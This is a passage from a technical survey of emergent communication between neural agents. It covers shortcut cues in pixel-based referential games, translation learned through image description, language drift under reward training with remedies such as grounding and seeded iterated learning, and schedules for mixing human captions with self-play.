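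In the attribute list, one number stands for "has a tail" and can change without affecting any other property, whereas no single pixel value in a picture of a red box stands for "red" or "box". If the box moves slightly, many pixel values change even though it is still a red box. If it turns blue, the values that change also encode its shape. Researchers call such properties entangled. Agents that see pixels have to find the properties before they can name them.

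Agents that see pixels can also communicate about many more properties than agents that see attribute lists. People chose each entry in an attribute list as something worth saying about the object, so a winning code has to use those attributes. A picture also contains the object's location, the brightness of each corner and thousands of other measurable quantities, and agents can win the round by communicating any that differs between the target and the distractors.

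The reward is the only training signal for all of this. At the start, the speaker's vision network computes nothing useful, its message is close to random, and the listener guesses. A failed round gives a reward of 0, which doesn't show whether the vision, the message or the listener was at fault. Once the agents begin to win rounds using some cue, training simultaneously strengthens the vision that detects it, the symbols that express it and the listener's response to those symbols, which leaves less reward to gain from any other cue. In some of the runs with pixels, the agents never learned to communicate.

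Images also make the code harder to measure. Topographic similarity requires a list of each object's properties. In the symbolic game that list is the input itself, but with images the experimenter must supply one. A perfectly orderly code for brightness would look random if the list left out brightness.

### Position and colour as shortcuts

The pixel game had four versions. In the last two, the target object was in a different place in the listener's picture than in the speaker's, so its location didn't help identify it.

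| Game | Candidates | Object's location | Different messages | Success, new pictures | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Same for both | 1,068 | 93.6% | 0.13 |
| B | 2 | Same for both | 13 | 93.4% | 0.006 |
| C | 2 | Different | 8 | 85.7% | 0.07 |
| D (colours and shapes equally common) | 2 | Different | 5 | 89.9% | 0.06 |

In game A, the beginning of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. People often do the same when they play such games. Cutting the distractors from 19 to one barely changed success, but the 13 remaining messages had no clear relation to the objects' properties. When location became useless, the agents mainly described colour instead, and in game D their five messages matched the five remaining colours perfectly.

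Agents using five equally common messages can win at most 90% of rounds with two candidates, so the agents in game D did as well as a colour code allows. Naming the shape as well would have raised success to 98.5%. Lazaridou and colleagues blame the vision network. When they trained a simple classifier to identify properties from the speaker's visual features, it got the colour right 82% of the time and the shape only 47%. They conclude that agents must be able to separate the properties before they can communicate about them.

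But the same kind of classifier identified the shape 90% of the time in game A, and the colour only 25%, so reward can evidently train a network to see shapes. With 20 candidates, knowing an object's rough position perfectly would win 69% of rounds, and knowing its shape as well would raise that to 92%, so a second property was well worth learning. In game D, knowing the colour was already enough to win 90% of rounds. It seems more likely that the agents learned too little about shape because they hardly needed it. The vision features are also an imperfect guide to the messages, since the classifier could still read position from them 86% of the time in game C, where position was useless.

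The contrast between lists and pixels isn't clear-cut. Topographic similarity was generally lower with pixels, but in game A it was as high as for the shortest symbolic messages, and the two studies used different objects, properties and numbers of candidates. Success fell by 17 points or more on new concepts and hardly at all on new pictures, but these generalisation tests aren't comparable because the new pictures seem to have shown the same 40 kinds of object in new scenes.

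Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, isolated the shortcuts by examining the messages directly. Each small picture showed one of three shapes, in one of three colours and one of two sizes, in one cell of a 3×3 grid. The listener chose from four candidates. After training, the researchers tested whether a separate network could recover each property from the message alone.

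| Difference between the agents' pictures | Success | Shape | Colour | Size | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 56% | 84% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Object's position | 91% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Brightness | 99% | 54% | 82% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| *Chance* | *25%* | *33%* | *33%* | *50%* | *33%* | *33%* |

When the speaker and listener saw identical pictures, the messages were mostly about the object's position. When the position differed between their pictures, the messages were about the object's own properties instead. Success fell from 99% to 91%, but this isn't a sign of worse communication, because even a listener that always knew the kind of object would win only about 92% of rounds with random distractors. Without position there are only 18 kinds, and the listener has to guess when a distractor is of the same kind as the target.

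Changing the brightness barely improved the messages, because the agents could still use position. Removing one shortcut may leave the agents with another. A penalty for long messages made the messages worse. It cut their length by about 45% and success by one point. The row and column remained easy to recover from the messages, but recovery of the colour fell from 84% to 45%.

The agents that had to describe the object did no better on new combinations of properties. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues trained new pairs without red triangles, blue squares or green circles and then tested them on these objects. Success was 60% with identical pictures but only 33% when the position differed, where chance was 25%. A speaker can give the location of a red triangle without having seen one before, but to describe the triangle itself, it needs signs for "red" and "triangle" that work in new combinations.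 The agents apparently hadn't developed such signs, even though their topographic similarity had risen from 0.31 to 0.38. The averages cover only three runs.

### Messages as fingerprints

People could at least learn to read a message about position. Agents can also win by sending a hash, for example of the brightness of a few patches. The hash can tell almost any two photographs apart but doesn't indicate what they show. Mihai and Hare treated this as the failure to avoid and looked for changes to the game that would prevent it.

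Mihai and Hare used photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cars and ships. The speaker saw the target and sent up to five symbols, and the listener chose from 128 candidates, about 14 of them from the target's class. To test whether the message was about the object, they looked at how the listener ranked all the candidates. If a message means "car", the other cars should come directly behind the target, which gives the class an average rank of 7.35. If it identifies only that particular image, the other cars are scattered over the whole ranking and the class has an average rank of about 60.

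| Vision network | Change to the game | Success | Average rank of target's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on labelled photographs | None | 90% | 46.3 |
| Random weights, never trained | None | 93% | 51.7 |
| Learned in the game | None | 94% | 57.1 |
| Learned in the game | Noise in speaker's picture | 94% | 57.3 |
| Learned in the game | Speaker's picture rotated | 92% | 55.8 |
| Learned in the game | Both pictures cropped and recoloured separately | 72% | 42.4 |
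| Learned in the game | Noise and rotation; speaker must also identify the rotation | 72% | 42.9 |
| Learned in the game | Separate cropping and recolouring, plus the rotation task | 53% | 37.2 |

In the unmodified game, the agents that learned their own vision had the highest success and came closest to pure fingerprinting. Even a network with random weights reached 93% success, which suggests that the game requires little of the agents' vision. Noise and rotation made almost no difference to the learned networks. Cropping and recolouring the two pictures separately worked much better, because a fingerprint of one version no longer matched the other. The rotation task also helped, because a network usually has to recognise something in a picture to tell whether it is upside down. The task worked less well when the listener had to identify the rotation from the message, with 58% success and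 an average rank of 48.8.

The best result is a little over 40% of the way from a pure fingerprint to a pure object code, but success fell from 94% to 53%. The two goals don't always conflict. Mihai and Hare also pretrained a vision network without labels, by training it to match altered versions of the same photograph. When they started the rotation game with this network and let it keep learning, success rose from 72% to 84% and the average rank improved from 42.9 to 40.2.

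It remains unclear what else the messages contained. In the version with the best rank, the target was among the listener's top five candidates 92% of the time, compared with 36% for a message that gave only the class. The extra information could be meaningful detail, such as the colour of a car, or a fingerprint of the image that survives cropping. Mihai and Hare say their measures can't separate the two. A code for background colour would also improve the average rank if, for example, most of the ships were on blue water.

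Testing agents on new kinds of object doesn't reveal whether they rely on low-level cues such as brightness, because those cues work as well for new objects as for familiar ones. In the ImageNet game of Dessì and colleagues, when both agents saw identical pictures in training, their success rate stayed at 91% on categories absent from training. When each agent saw a separately altered version of the picture, success fell from 82% to 72%. When the agents with identical pictures also shared a single vision network, their symbols had no significant relation to the objects' categories, and they could communicate about noise 85% of the time. With altered pictures, some symbols stood for recognisable groups, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark.

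### What pretrained vision leaves unsolved

With pretrained features, the agents don't have to learn to see from the reward, but their messages can still be fingerprints. In the CIFAR-10 game, using a network trained on labelled photographs moved the messages only about a quarter of the way from a fingerprint to an object code. The network's features still contained enough incidental detail to tell 128 pictures apart. And when the messages do follow human categories, this is partly because people labelled the training photographs. Dessì and colleagues trained their vision networks from scratch partly for this reason.

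An experimenter can pretrain without labels. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them, and keeps it unchanged during the game. The speaker turns the compressed picture into symbols, and the listener uses them to produce a compressed picture from which the autoencoder can rebuild the original. The error depends on the whole picture, so a code that only distinguishes the target from a few other pictures isn't enough. But the error measures differences between pixels, so a large patch of sky may contribute more to it than a small bird.

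Mahaut and colleagues measured how much detail agents convey when their pretrained networks stay unchanged and they learn to play with random distractors. The agents succeeded in close to 99% of ordinary rounds. When all 32 candidates came from the same class, so that the listener had to pick, for example, one magpie from a group of magpies, success fell to between 47% and 49% for agents trained in pairs and to 37% for agents trained in a larger group, where chance was 3%. Success also depended on picture quality. Two agents with different vision networks succeeded 95% of the time on unfamiliar photographs of places, but only 26% of the time on the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-100.

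## Agents that describe photographs in human languages

Agents with pretrained vision can still send messages that identify a photograph without describing what it shows, but training on human captions can help steer them towards a code that people understand. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017) trained speakers on captions and on the listener's choices at the same time. Their aim was translation, so two agents with different native languages describe photographs to each other, and each learns to translate the other's language without training on any sentence paired with its translation. Lowe and colleagues later turned this game into their English caption game.

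### Two native speakers

Suppose one agent's native language is English and the other's is Japanese. Each has its own photographs with captions in its own language, and the two collections share no photographs. In the English half of the game, the program draws a target from the English collection, and the English agent, which sees only the target, describes it. The Japanese agent reads the description and picks the target out of K candidates. In the other half, they exchange roles. Lee and colleagues used two candidates because more distractors sped up learning at first but didn't improve the translations.

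Each agent has an image encoder that turns the features of a photograph into a vector, a speaker module that turns such a vector into a sentence in the agent's native language, and a foreign-language encoder that turns the other agent's sentences into vectors.

The speaker learns from captions by predicting them one word at a time. For a photograph i with a human caption m, whose words are m₁, m₂ and so on, the speaker loss is

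$$J_{\text{spk}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,m)}\sum_{t}\log p(m_t\mid m_{<t},\,i)$$

where N is the number of training examples. The loss is low when the speaker gives a high probability to each word that the person wrote, given the photograph and the words before it.

The listener compares the vector for the message with the vector for each candidate. Write d²ₖ for the mean squared difference between the message and candidate k. The candidate's score is 1/d²ₖ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

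$$J_{\text{lsn}}=-\log\frac{\exp(1/d_{\text{target}}^2)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(1/d_k^2)}$$

If the target is at distance 1 and the distractor at distance 2, the scores are 1 and 0.25, and the listener gives the target a probability of 68%. Halving the target's distance raises its score to 4 and its probability to 98%.

The listener trains only on the listener loss, so every foreign sentence it learns from comes from the other agent, not from people. The speaker trains on the sum of both losses, and the straight-through estimator carries the listener's error back through the words.

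Lee and colleagues chose the inverse square because training on the plain squared error slowed down early. The slope of d² is 2d, which shrinks as the message gets close to its target. In their appendix, they explain the advantage with a simplified loss, −log(1/d²), whose slope, 2/d, grows as d shrinks. With the softmax included, the slope is 2(1 − p)/d³, where p is the probability of the target. If the distractor is at distance 2, the slope is about 0.001 when the target is at distance 10, 0.64 at distance 1 and 0.37 at distance 0.5. Learning therefore starts very slowly, speeds up as the vectors approach each other, and slows down again once p is close to 1.

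### How translation arises

The Japanese agent uses the same image encoder for speaking and listening. When it speaks, the encoder turns the target image into a vector, and the speaker module describes that vector in Japanese. When it listens, the encoder turns each candidate image into a vector, and the agent learns to map the English message to a vector close to that of the correct image. After enough rounds, an English sentence about a dog has a vector similar to that of a photograph of a dog. The agent can then pass the sentence's vector to its Japanese speaker module, which describes it as though it came from a photograph.

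A loss based on cosine similarity makes two vectors point the same way but lets their lengths differ. The speaker module has to start from the whole vector, including its length, which is another reason to use a distance in the loss.

Lee and colleagues tested the explanation by giving each agent separate image encoders for speaking and listening. The agents picked the target about as often as before, but their translations became much worse, so referential success did not show whether an agent could translate.

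In the simplest version of the game, each message was one word. The pictures came from image searches for 500 common concepts in six languages, with up to 20 pictures per concept and language. To translate "dog" into German, an agent had to rank "Hund" first among 500 words. Agents ranked the right word first 56.39% of the time, averaged over all 30 translation directions. The best baseline, which involved no learning, compared the pictures for "dog" directly with the pictures for each German word and was right 53.00% of the time. The agents' lead shrank to less than one percentage point when the right word only had to be among the top 20.

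The errors show how much the agents depended on the pictures. Most of the pictures for the English word "fox" contained a person, so the German agent placed "fox" closest to "celebrity" and "girl". The pictures for "Fuchs" showed the animal, and the English agent placed that word near the German words for kangaroo and lion.

### Sentences, and how BLEU scores them

For whole sentences, Lee and colleagues needed a measure of translation quality and used BLEU, the standard score in machine translation since 2002. BLEU compares the machine's sentence with one or more human reference translations:

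$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same share for runs of two, three and four neighbouring words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The middle factor lowers the score if the machine's text, of length c, is shorter than the reference, of length r.

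BLEU measures how much wording a machine's sentence shares with a reference. If the reference is "a dog is running on the green grass" and the machine produces "a dog runs on the green grass", six of the machine's seven words match, as do four of its six word pairs, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The fourth root of the product of these fractions is 0.49. Multiplying that by a length factor of 0.87 gives a score of 42 out of 100, even though the two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set, which makes the score less erratic. Scores are comparable only with others on the same test.

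Lee and colleagues used three sets of captioned photographs. Two came from Multi30k, which has about 30,000 photographs. One paired each English caption with a professional German translation, and the other had five English and five German captions per photograph, all written independently. The third combined the COCO photographs and their English captions with Japanese captions from the STAIR collection. The researchers split the training photographs in each set in half, keeping only the English captions for one half and only the German or Japanese captions for the other.

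The strongest baselines were versions of a system by Hideki Nakayama and Noriki Nishida, which also links two languages through pictures but learns only from human captions, with no messages between agents.

| System | Multi30k, translated captions: En→De / De→En | Multi30k, independent captions: En→De / De→En | COCO and STAIR: En→Ja / Ja→En |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the caption of the most similar photograph | 1.4 / 1.8 | 3.8 / 5.9 | 15.9 / 10.9 |
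| Translation model trained on captions of similar photographs | 3.1 / 3.4 | 6.8 / 14.8 | 32.2 / 22.4 |
| Nakayama and Nishida, best version for each direction | 5.1 / 6.6 | 13.5 / 18.5 | 33.1 / 23.6 |
| Agents, trained from scratch | 5.8 / 7.2 | 14.8 / 17.7 | 33.3 / 23.7 |
| Agents, pretrained on captions, everything adapts | 5.0 / 6.1 | 13.4 / 17.4 | 33.6 / 23.2 |
| Agents, pretrained, speaker module fixed | 6.5 / 7.4 | 14.9 / 19.8 | 33.0 / 23.6 |
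| Agents, pretrained, speaker module and image encoder fixed | 5.8 / 7.4 | 13.9 / 18.7 | 35.3 / 24.6 |
| Translation model trained on real sentence pairs | 17.2 / 16.7 | 20.0 / 21.4 | 38.6 / 28.4 |

On COCO, the best agents scored within about four points of a model trained on real sentence pairs, but they trailed it by about ten points on the professionally translated captions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger gap is due to that set's small size and high quality.

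Lee and colleagues conclude from the comparison with Nakayama and Nishida that communication helps agents learn to translate. The table supports this only if communication includes reading another agent's captions without influencing them. In the version with the speaker module and image encoder fixed, only the foreign-language encoder learned, so the listener's mistakes never changed what the speaker wrote. That version still beat Nakayama and Nishida's system in all six directions and had the best scores on COCO. Lee and colleagues suggest that it did better because the listener reads freshly generated descriptions, which are more varied than a fixed set of human captions. Letting the image encoder adapt as well improved the results on Multi30k, but letting the speaker module adapt too made them worse in five of the six directions.

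The claim that training needs no sentence pairs also has a small exception. Lee and colleagues stopped training when BLEU stopped improving on a validation set, and computing BLEU requires reference translations.

They also trained a community of three agents that spoke English, German and French. Average BLEU over the six directions was 4.8 with separate pairs and 6.5 with the community. When each speaker had no more captions than in a separate pair, the community's average was 4.9, so nearly all the improvement came from the additional captions.

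An agent that translates by way of pictures tends to describe a likely picture. One such agent translated a German sentence about a dog jumping in front of a white fence into an English one about two dogs playing with a ball in the grass. It translated a news sentence about people who swim in the Dead Sea all year as "a man is surfing in the ocean", though most of the sentence's words were also missing from its vocabulary.

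Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, tried the game with mBART, a language model already trained on 25 languages. They combined it with back-translation, in which a model translates ordinary text and then learns to recover the original from its translation. Adding the picture game changed BLEU from 14.9 to 15.3 for Chinese, from 22.4 to 21.9 for German, from 3.6 to 3.4 for Nepali and from 3.0 to almost zero for Sinhala. When the speaker instead read an English caption of the target, translation improved at least slightly for all four languages, and Nepali reached 4.1. All these scores are the best of three runs, and results varied a lot between runs. Downey and colleagues think the picture version failed because nothing made the vectors for pictures resemble the vectors for sentences. Separate image encoders had caused a similar problem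 in the earlier game.

### Measuring drift in a relay

The speakers in the picture game kept learning from captions throughout, so the experiment can't show what reward alone does to a speaker that already knows a language. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this with a translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. The speaker translates a French image caption into English, and the listener translates the English into German. This isn't a referential game, since the listener doesn't choose an image from a set of candidates. Every French caption in Multi30k comes with an English and a German version, so the researchers could check the English message as well as the final German translation.

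Lee and colleagues first trained both agents on translated talks. They then trained the speaker with REINFORCE, and its reward was the log-probability that the listener assigned to the correct German sentence. Meanwhile, the listener learned to translate the speaker's messages. These messages became very long because nothing in the training encouraged the speaker to stop, so they capped each message at the length of the French sentence.

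They tried two additions to the reward. With m for the English message, g for the correct German sentence and v for the photograph, the full reward is

$$R=\log p_{\text{listener}}(g\mid m)+\beta_{\text{LM}}\log p_{\text{LM}}(m)+\beta_{G}\log p_{G}(v\mid m)$$

Each β is the weight on one term, and setting it to zero removes that term. The language-model term is high when a separate model, trained on English text, assigns the message a high probability, regardless of what the French sentence means. The grounding term is high when a retrieval model, trained earlier on photographs with English captions, can identify the right photograph from the message. The grounding term in effect adds a referential game with the retrieval model as a fixed listener.

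| Training on the captions | BLEU of the English message | BLEU of the German result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language model trained on Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With language model trained on COCO captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With grounding and the Wikipedia model | 23.65 | 27.87 |
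| With grounding and the COCO model | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Reward training raised the German score by about eight points but lowered the English score by 15 points, more than half its value. About six of the eight points could be gained with the speaker fixed, because the listener was adapting to captions after being trained on talks. The change in the speaker's language therefore added only about two points to the German score while causing the whole loss in English.

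The language model preserved far more of the English than grounding in pictures did. Grounding alone raised the English score by about two points, roughly the size of the variation between runs. Adding it to a language model raised the score by between one and two points. Lee and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant, but they compared sentences from only one run per method, so the test can't show whether new runs would give the same result. Training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia text helped the English more than grounding did.

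The grounding model also had an advantage. It was trained on Flickr30k, which Multi30k extends, so its training data probably included English captions of the same photographs.

### What happened to the words

BLEU shows that the English got worse but not how, so Lee and colleagues counted words. Speakers trained for the German reward alone used the most common English words much less than people do, perhaps because words like "the" give the listener little information. They used more different words than the pretrained speaker over the whole development set (3,197 against 2,867), but fewer per sentence (9.2 against 12.0) because they repeated words. The language-model reward led speakers to overuse common words and produce stray quotation marks, which are frequent in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions. With both additions, word frequencies stayed closest to those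 of the pretrained speaker.

Counts by word class suggest that grounding helps the speaker keep adjectives that it loses when only the language model is added. When the human translation contained an adjective, the reward-only speaker used the same adjective 32% of the time. Adding the language model lowered this to 21%, and adding grounding as well raised it to 33%. For one photograph of an old man in a black jacket, the reward-only speaker sent "a old teaching black watching on the table", and repeated "table" several more times. With the language model, it mentioned the man and his jacket but not the colour. With both the language model and grounding, it sent "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

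The German listener still wrote "mann" when it read the message with "teaching", so the pair had a working code that an English reader would misunderstand. One pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", although no training sentence connected the two words. In theory, agents can reassign words without losing reward, and here a pair did so during ordinary training. Lee and colleagues found no such cases when the speaker had both additions. (Later work divides language drift into three kinds, and the relay shows two of them, lost grammar and changed meanings.)

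### Seeded iterated learning

Both of these remedies need an extra model and a suitable weight for it. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) changed the order of training instead of the reward. They took the idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner that hears a limited number of examples picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so the exceptions tend to disappear.

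The method begins with a pretrained speaker and listener, called the students, and repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game for reward. In the relay this took 4,000 updates.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many inputs, choosing the most probable word each time.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages, but only for 200 updates, so that it can't memorise them.
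5. Keep the student speaker fixed and train the student listener to understand it, for 300 updates.

The next teachers are copies of the improved students, so progress on the task accumulates. When Lu and colleagues instead went back to the original pretrained speaker each time, the task score soon stopped rising.

They repeated the French-English-German relay with the straight-through estimator instead of REINFORCE. They also tested the usual alternative of continuing to train the agents on human translations while training them for reward. The retrieval column shows how often a separate model found the right photograph among 20 from the English message.

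| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Reward and human data, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Reward and human data, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Reward and human data, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level. It beat a well-chosen mixture of reward and human data by only about one point on the German score, and the mixture did slightly better on both measures of English. The repeated imitation has to continue for as long as the agents train for reward. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply.

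A language model assigned a higher probability to the English from seeded iterated learning than to the English from any other method, including the pretrained speaker. The English from seeded iterated learning could still be ungrammatical. One message, about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, read "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu and colleagues asked 22 participants to choose between pairs of translations. When participants saw only the English, they preferred the human translation to the one from seeded iterated learning 98% of the time. When they also saw the French original, they preferred seeded iterated learning to the pretrained speaker in 60% of comparisons, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance.

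In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found problems with both methods. They trained the agents for longer, and the English of agents trained on a mixture of reward and human data suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human data more weight only delayed this. At the point of collapse, the two losses began to push the speaker's weights in opposite directions, possibly because the human data came from talks and the game used captions. Agents trained with seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but they gave a lower probability to human-written sentences. Adding human data to the teachers' training avoided the collapse and gave the highest English BLEU, although mixing reward and human data without iterated learning still predicted human sentences better.

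### Does natural language cost reward?

In the relay, the language-model reward improved both the English and the German, so drift wasn't the price of doing the task well. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about large language models that write out their reasoning and earn reward only for the final answer. They define drift as the average divergence between what people would write for a prompt x and what the model π writes:

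$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The divergence D_KL is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something that people might write approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller prove that training for reward alone allows unlimited drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, while supervised learning keeps drift within a finite limit. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

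The second proof depends heavily on the definition of drift. The model with the highest reward always gives the single most likely answer. People sometimes give other answers, so that model's drift is infinite even if its reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that a model whose human-like but wrong reasoning led to right answers would have changed what the reasoning means. Some practical evidence supports them, since a penalty for mixing languages made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning more readable but lowered its performance.

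Their proof doesn't show how much reward agents lose for a given amount of natural language, and in the relay this loss varied widely. Raising the weight on human data from 0.1 to 1 recovered more than ten points in English and lost less than a tenth of a point in German. Raising it from 1 to 5 gained only one more point in English and lost almost three in German.

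## The English caption game as a test of how to train speakers and listeners

In the French-English-German relay, agents could train for reward and keep their English if the human data had the right weight. Lowe and colleagues studied whether agents with a limited number of human examples should learn from people first, play with each other first, or switch between the two. They call any combination of the two "supervised self-play". Human examples are expensive and self-play needs only computing time, so whatever agents can learn from each other reduces the number of examples they need from people.

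The argument for training on both human examples and the game is that the target language, such as English, agrees with the examples and lets players win. The examples don't cover everything players might need to say, and players can win with many different codes, so training on both should narrow the choice of language.

### Two games

The simpler of their two games is symbolic. Each object has six properties, such as shape and colour, and each property has ten types, such as triangle or square, which makes a million possible objects. The speaker receives the object's six types and sends six words from a vocabulary of 60. The listener has to reconstruct the object by naming the type of every property, with no candidates to choose from. A program supplies the target language, which is perfectly regular, with one word for each of the 60 types. The score is the number of examples the agents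 need before the listener gets 95% right on new objects, so lower is better.

Lowe and colleagues estimate that an ideal learner with hand-picked examples would need 14. Nine objects with no type in common show the learner 54 of the words in nine groups of six, and the six words left over form a tenth group. The learner then knows which six types go with each group of words, but not which word is which. More objects, each mixing types from different groups, can settle this. Lowe and colleagues allow five of them, but five objects contain only 30 words, so half the vocabulary never appears in this step. Completing their plan takes nine objects, for a total of 18. (A learner that knew the properties always came in the same order could manage with 11.)

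The image game uses photographs and captions from COCO and Flickr30k. The speaker sees only the target, represented by 2,048 features from ResNet-50, and sends at most 15 words from a vocabulary of 100. The listener picks the target from ten candidates, nine of them random distractors, and learns with the inverse-distance loss from Lee and colleagues' translation game. Lowe and colleagues dropped every caption with more than 30% of its words outside the vocabulary.

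In both games, the final test pairs the listener with an expert speaker of the target language. In the image game, that language is the English of the human captions, and the score is the listener's success on new photographs after training on a fixed number of captions. Unlike ordinary referential success, this score falls if the two agents have swapped the meanings of "cat" and "dog".

### Human examples before self-play

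Lowe and colleagues varied how many of the examples the agents received at the start rather than after self-play. The agents did best when they received all the examples at the start. In the symbolic game, they needed the fewest examples this way. In the image game, with 10,000 captions in total, the listener succeeded most often with the expert. This counts against a common plan in emergent language research, to let agents develop a code from nothing and then translate it into a human language.

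One reason they give is that agents may never find a code, because they can get stuck at the babbling equilibrium. While the listener ignores the message, the expected reward is 1/K for every message m, and the speaker's average gradient is

$$\sum_m \frac{1}{K}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(m\mid t)=\frac{1}{K}\,\nabla_\theta\sum_m p_\theta(m\mid t)=\frac{1}{K}\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because the probabilities of all messages always add up to 1. A few human examples move both agents away from babbling before self-play begins.

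However, babbling can't explain much of the result in games this simple. Agents in many of the earlier image games found a winning code without any human examples, and so did agents in a small version of Lowe and colleagues' symbolic game. The harder problem is that the winning code is usually not the language the agents were meant to learn.

Lowe and colleagues also argue that an emergent language is too different from the target language to be a useful start. In the symbolic game, supervised learning followed by self-play beat supervised learning alone only when the agents had at least 17 examples before self-play. In the image game, the researchers trained one population of 50 agents that started with 1,000 captions and another that started with 10,000, then combined each population into a single agent. Both combined agents could play with unfamiliar members of their own population, but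 the one from the 10,000-caption population did much better with the expert. More captions would improve a listener's English under almost any method, so the more telling result is that the agent from the 1,000-caption population had learned a shared code and still understood the expert poorly.

### Ten words for one property

The last reason is that supervised learning doesn't properly repair a code that agents have already developed. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with the small symbolic game, which has one property, ten types and ten words. Suppose the property is colour and the human examples cover the words for only four of the ten colours.

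If the agents learn from the examples first, four words have their proper meanings when self-play begins. The game then rewards the agents for giving the other six colours different words, so they assign them the six unused words. The resulting language agrees with the examples and lets the agents win every round.

If self-play comes first, the agents settle on one of 10!, or about 3.6 million, winning codes. Perhaps word 7 means red and word 0 means blue. The human examples then teach the listener that word 0 means red, but they don't include word 7, so the listener now takes both words to mean red and has no word for blue. If the examples change only the four words they cover, an average of 2.4 colours are left without a word.

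This explains how the repaired code becomes incoherent, but less about the score with an expert. Agents that learn from the examples first and then fill the gaps can assign the six remaining words in 720 ways, all of which the game rewards equally. On average, one of the six words will match the target language by luck, so the listener understands an average of five of the expert's ten words, compared with 4.6 when self-play comes first. The advantage of learning from the examples first must come mostly from richer languages, in which agents meet known words in new combinations. Knowing the word for red doesn't help an agent with the word for purple, but an agent that has learned "dog" and "beach" from captions can practise on an uncaptioned photograph of a dog on a beach.

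Lowe and colleagues also tested whether a better emergent language would solve the problem. They used a program to generate 50 languages with the same regular structure as the target language, but with the word meanings and the order of the properties shuffled. They trained one agent to imitate speakers of all 50, then gave it examples of the target language. It needed three times as many examples as an agent that had imitated 50 agents trained on examples first.

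Imitation is probably part of the cause. If a word means "red" in one language, "square" in another and "large" in a third, an agent that imitates all of them learns that the word could mean almost anything. The languages share the rule that every type has its own word, but plain imitation doesn't teach that rule. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could in theory infer the rule from the 50 languages and then use the examples only to find out which word goes with which type. Their result is therefore evidence against developing a language first and adjusting it afterwards with current methods, but not against every use of emergent languages.

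### Why one block of captions isn't enough

Lowe and colleagues compared several schedules:

| Schedule | Order of training |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | Self-play until success stops rising, then human examples |
| Examples first | Human examples until the agents stop improving, then self-play |
| Random | Each update uses human examples with a fixed probability (0.75), and otherwise self-play |
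| Alternating | Human examples first, then blocks of self-play and blocks of human examples in turn |
| Alternating, speaker fixed | As above, but the speaker stays unchanged after the first block of examples |
| Alternating, speaker sometimes fixed | As above, but the speaker stays unchanged only half the time, at random |

An example in the code that Lowe and colleagues published alternates 50 self-play updates with 50 supervised updates for each agent.

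In the image game, "examples first" did much worse than the schedules that kept returning to the captions. This is compatible with the advice to use human examples before self-play, because the alternating schedules also begin with all the captions. Lowe and colleagues varied the number of starting examples to test whether to hold some back, and compared schedules to test whether agents should see the same examples again. Agents should start with all the human examples and then return to them repeatedly.

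The training curves show why the repetition matters. Under the alternating schedule, the listener's success with the expert usually fell after a block of self-play, and the next block of captions raised it above its earlier level. An agent whose training stops after self-play is left at a low point, much as Lu and colleagues' speaker was when its repeated imitation ended early.

Lowe and colleagues interpret self-play as a regulariser, which is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting its examples in ways that fail on new ones. Alternating between the two kinds of update works roughly like minimising a single sum,

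$$J=J_{\text{supervised}}+\lambda\,J_{\text{self-play}}$$

where the relative length of the blocks sets the weight λ. Many settings of the network's weights fit 10,000 captions about equally well. Self-play favours those in which the speaker's messages also separate photographs, and in which the listener can use the messages. Each block of self-play moves the agents away from the captions, and each block of captions brings them back, ideally to a different place that satisfies both conditions better.

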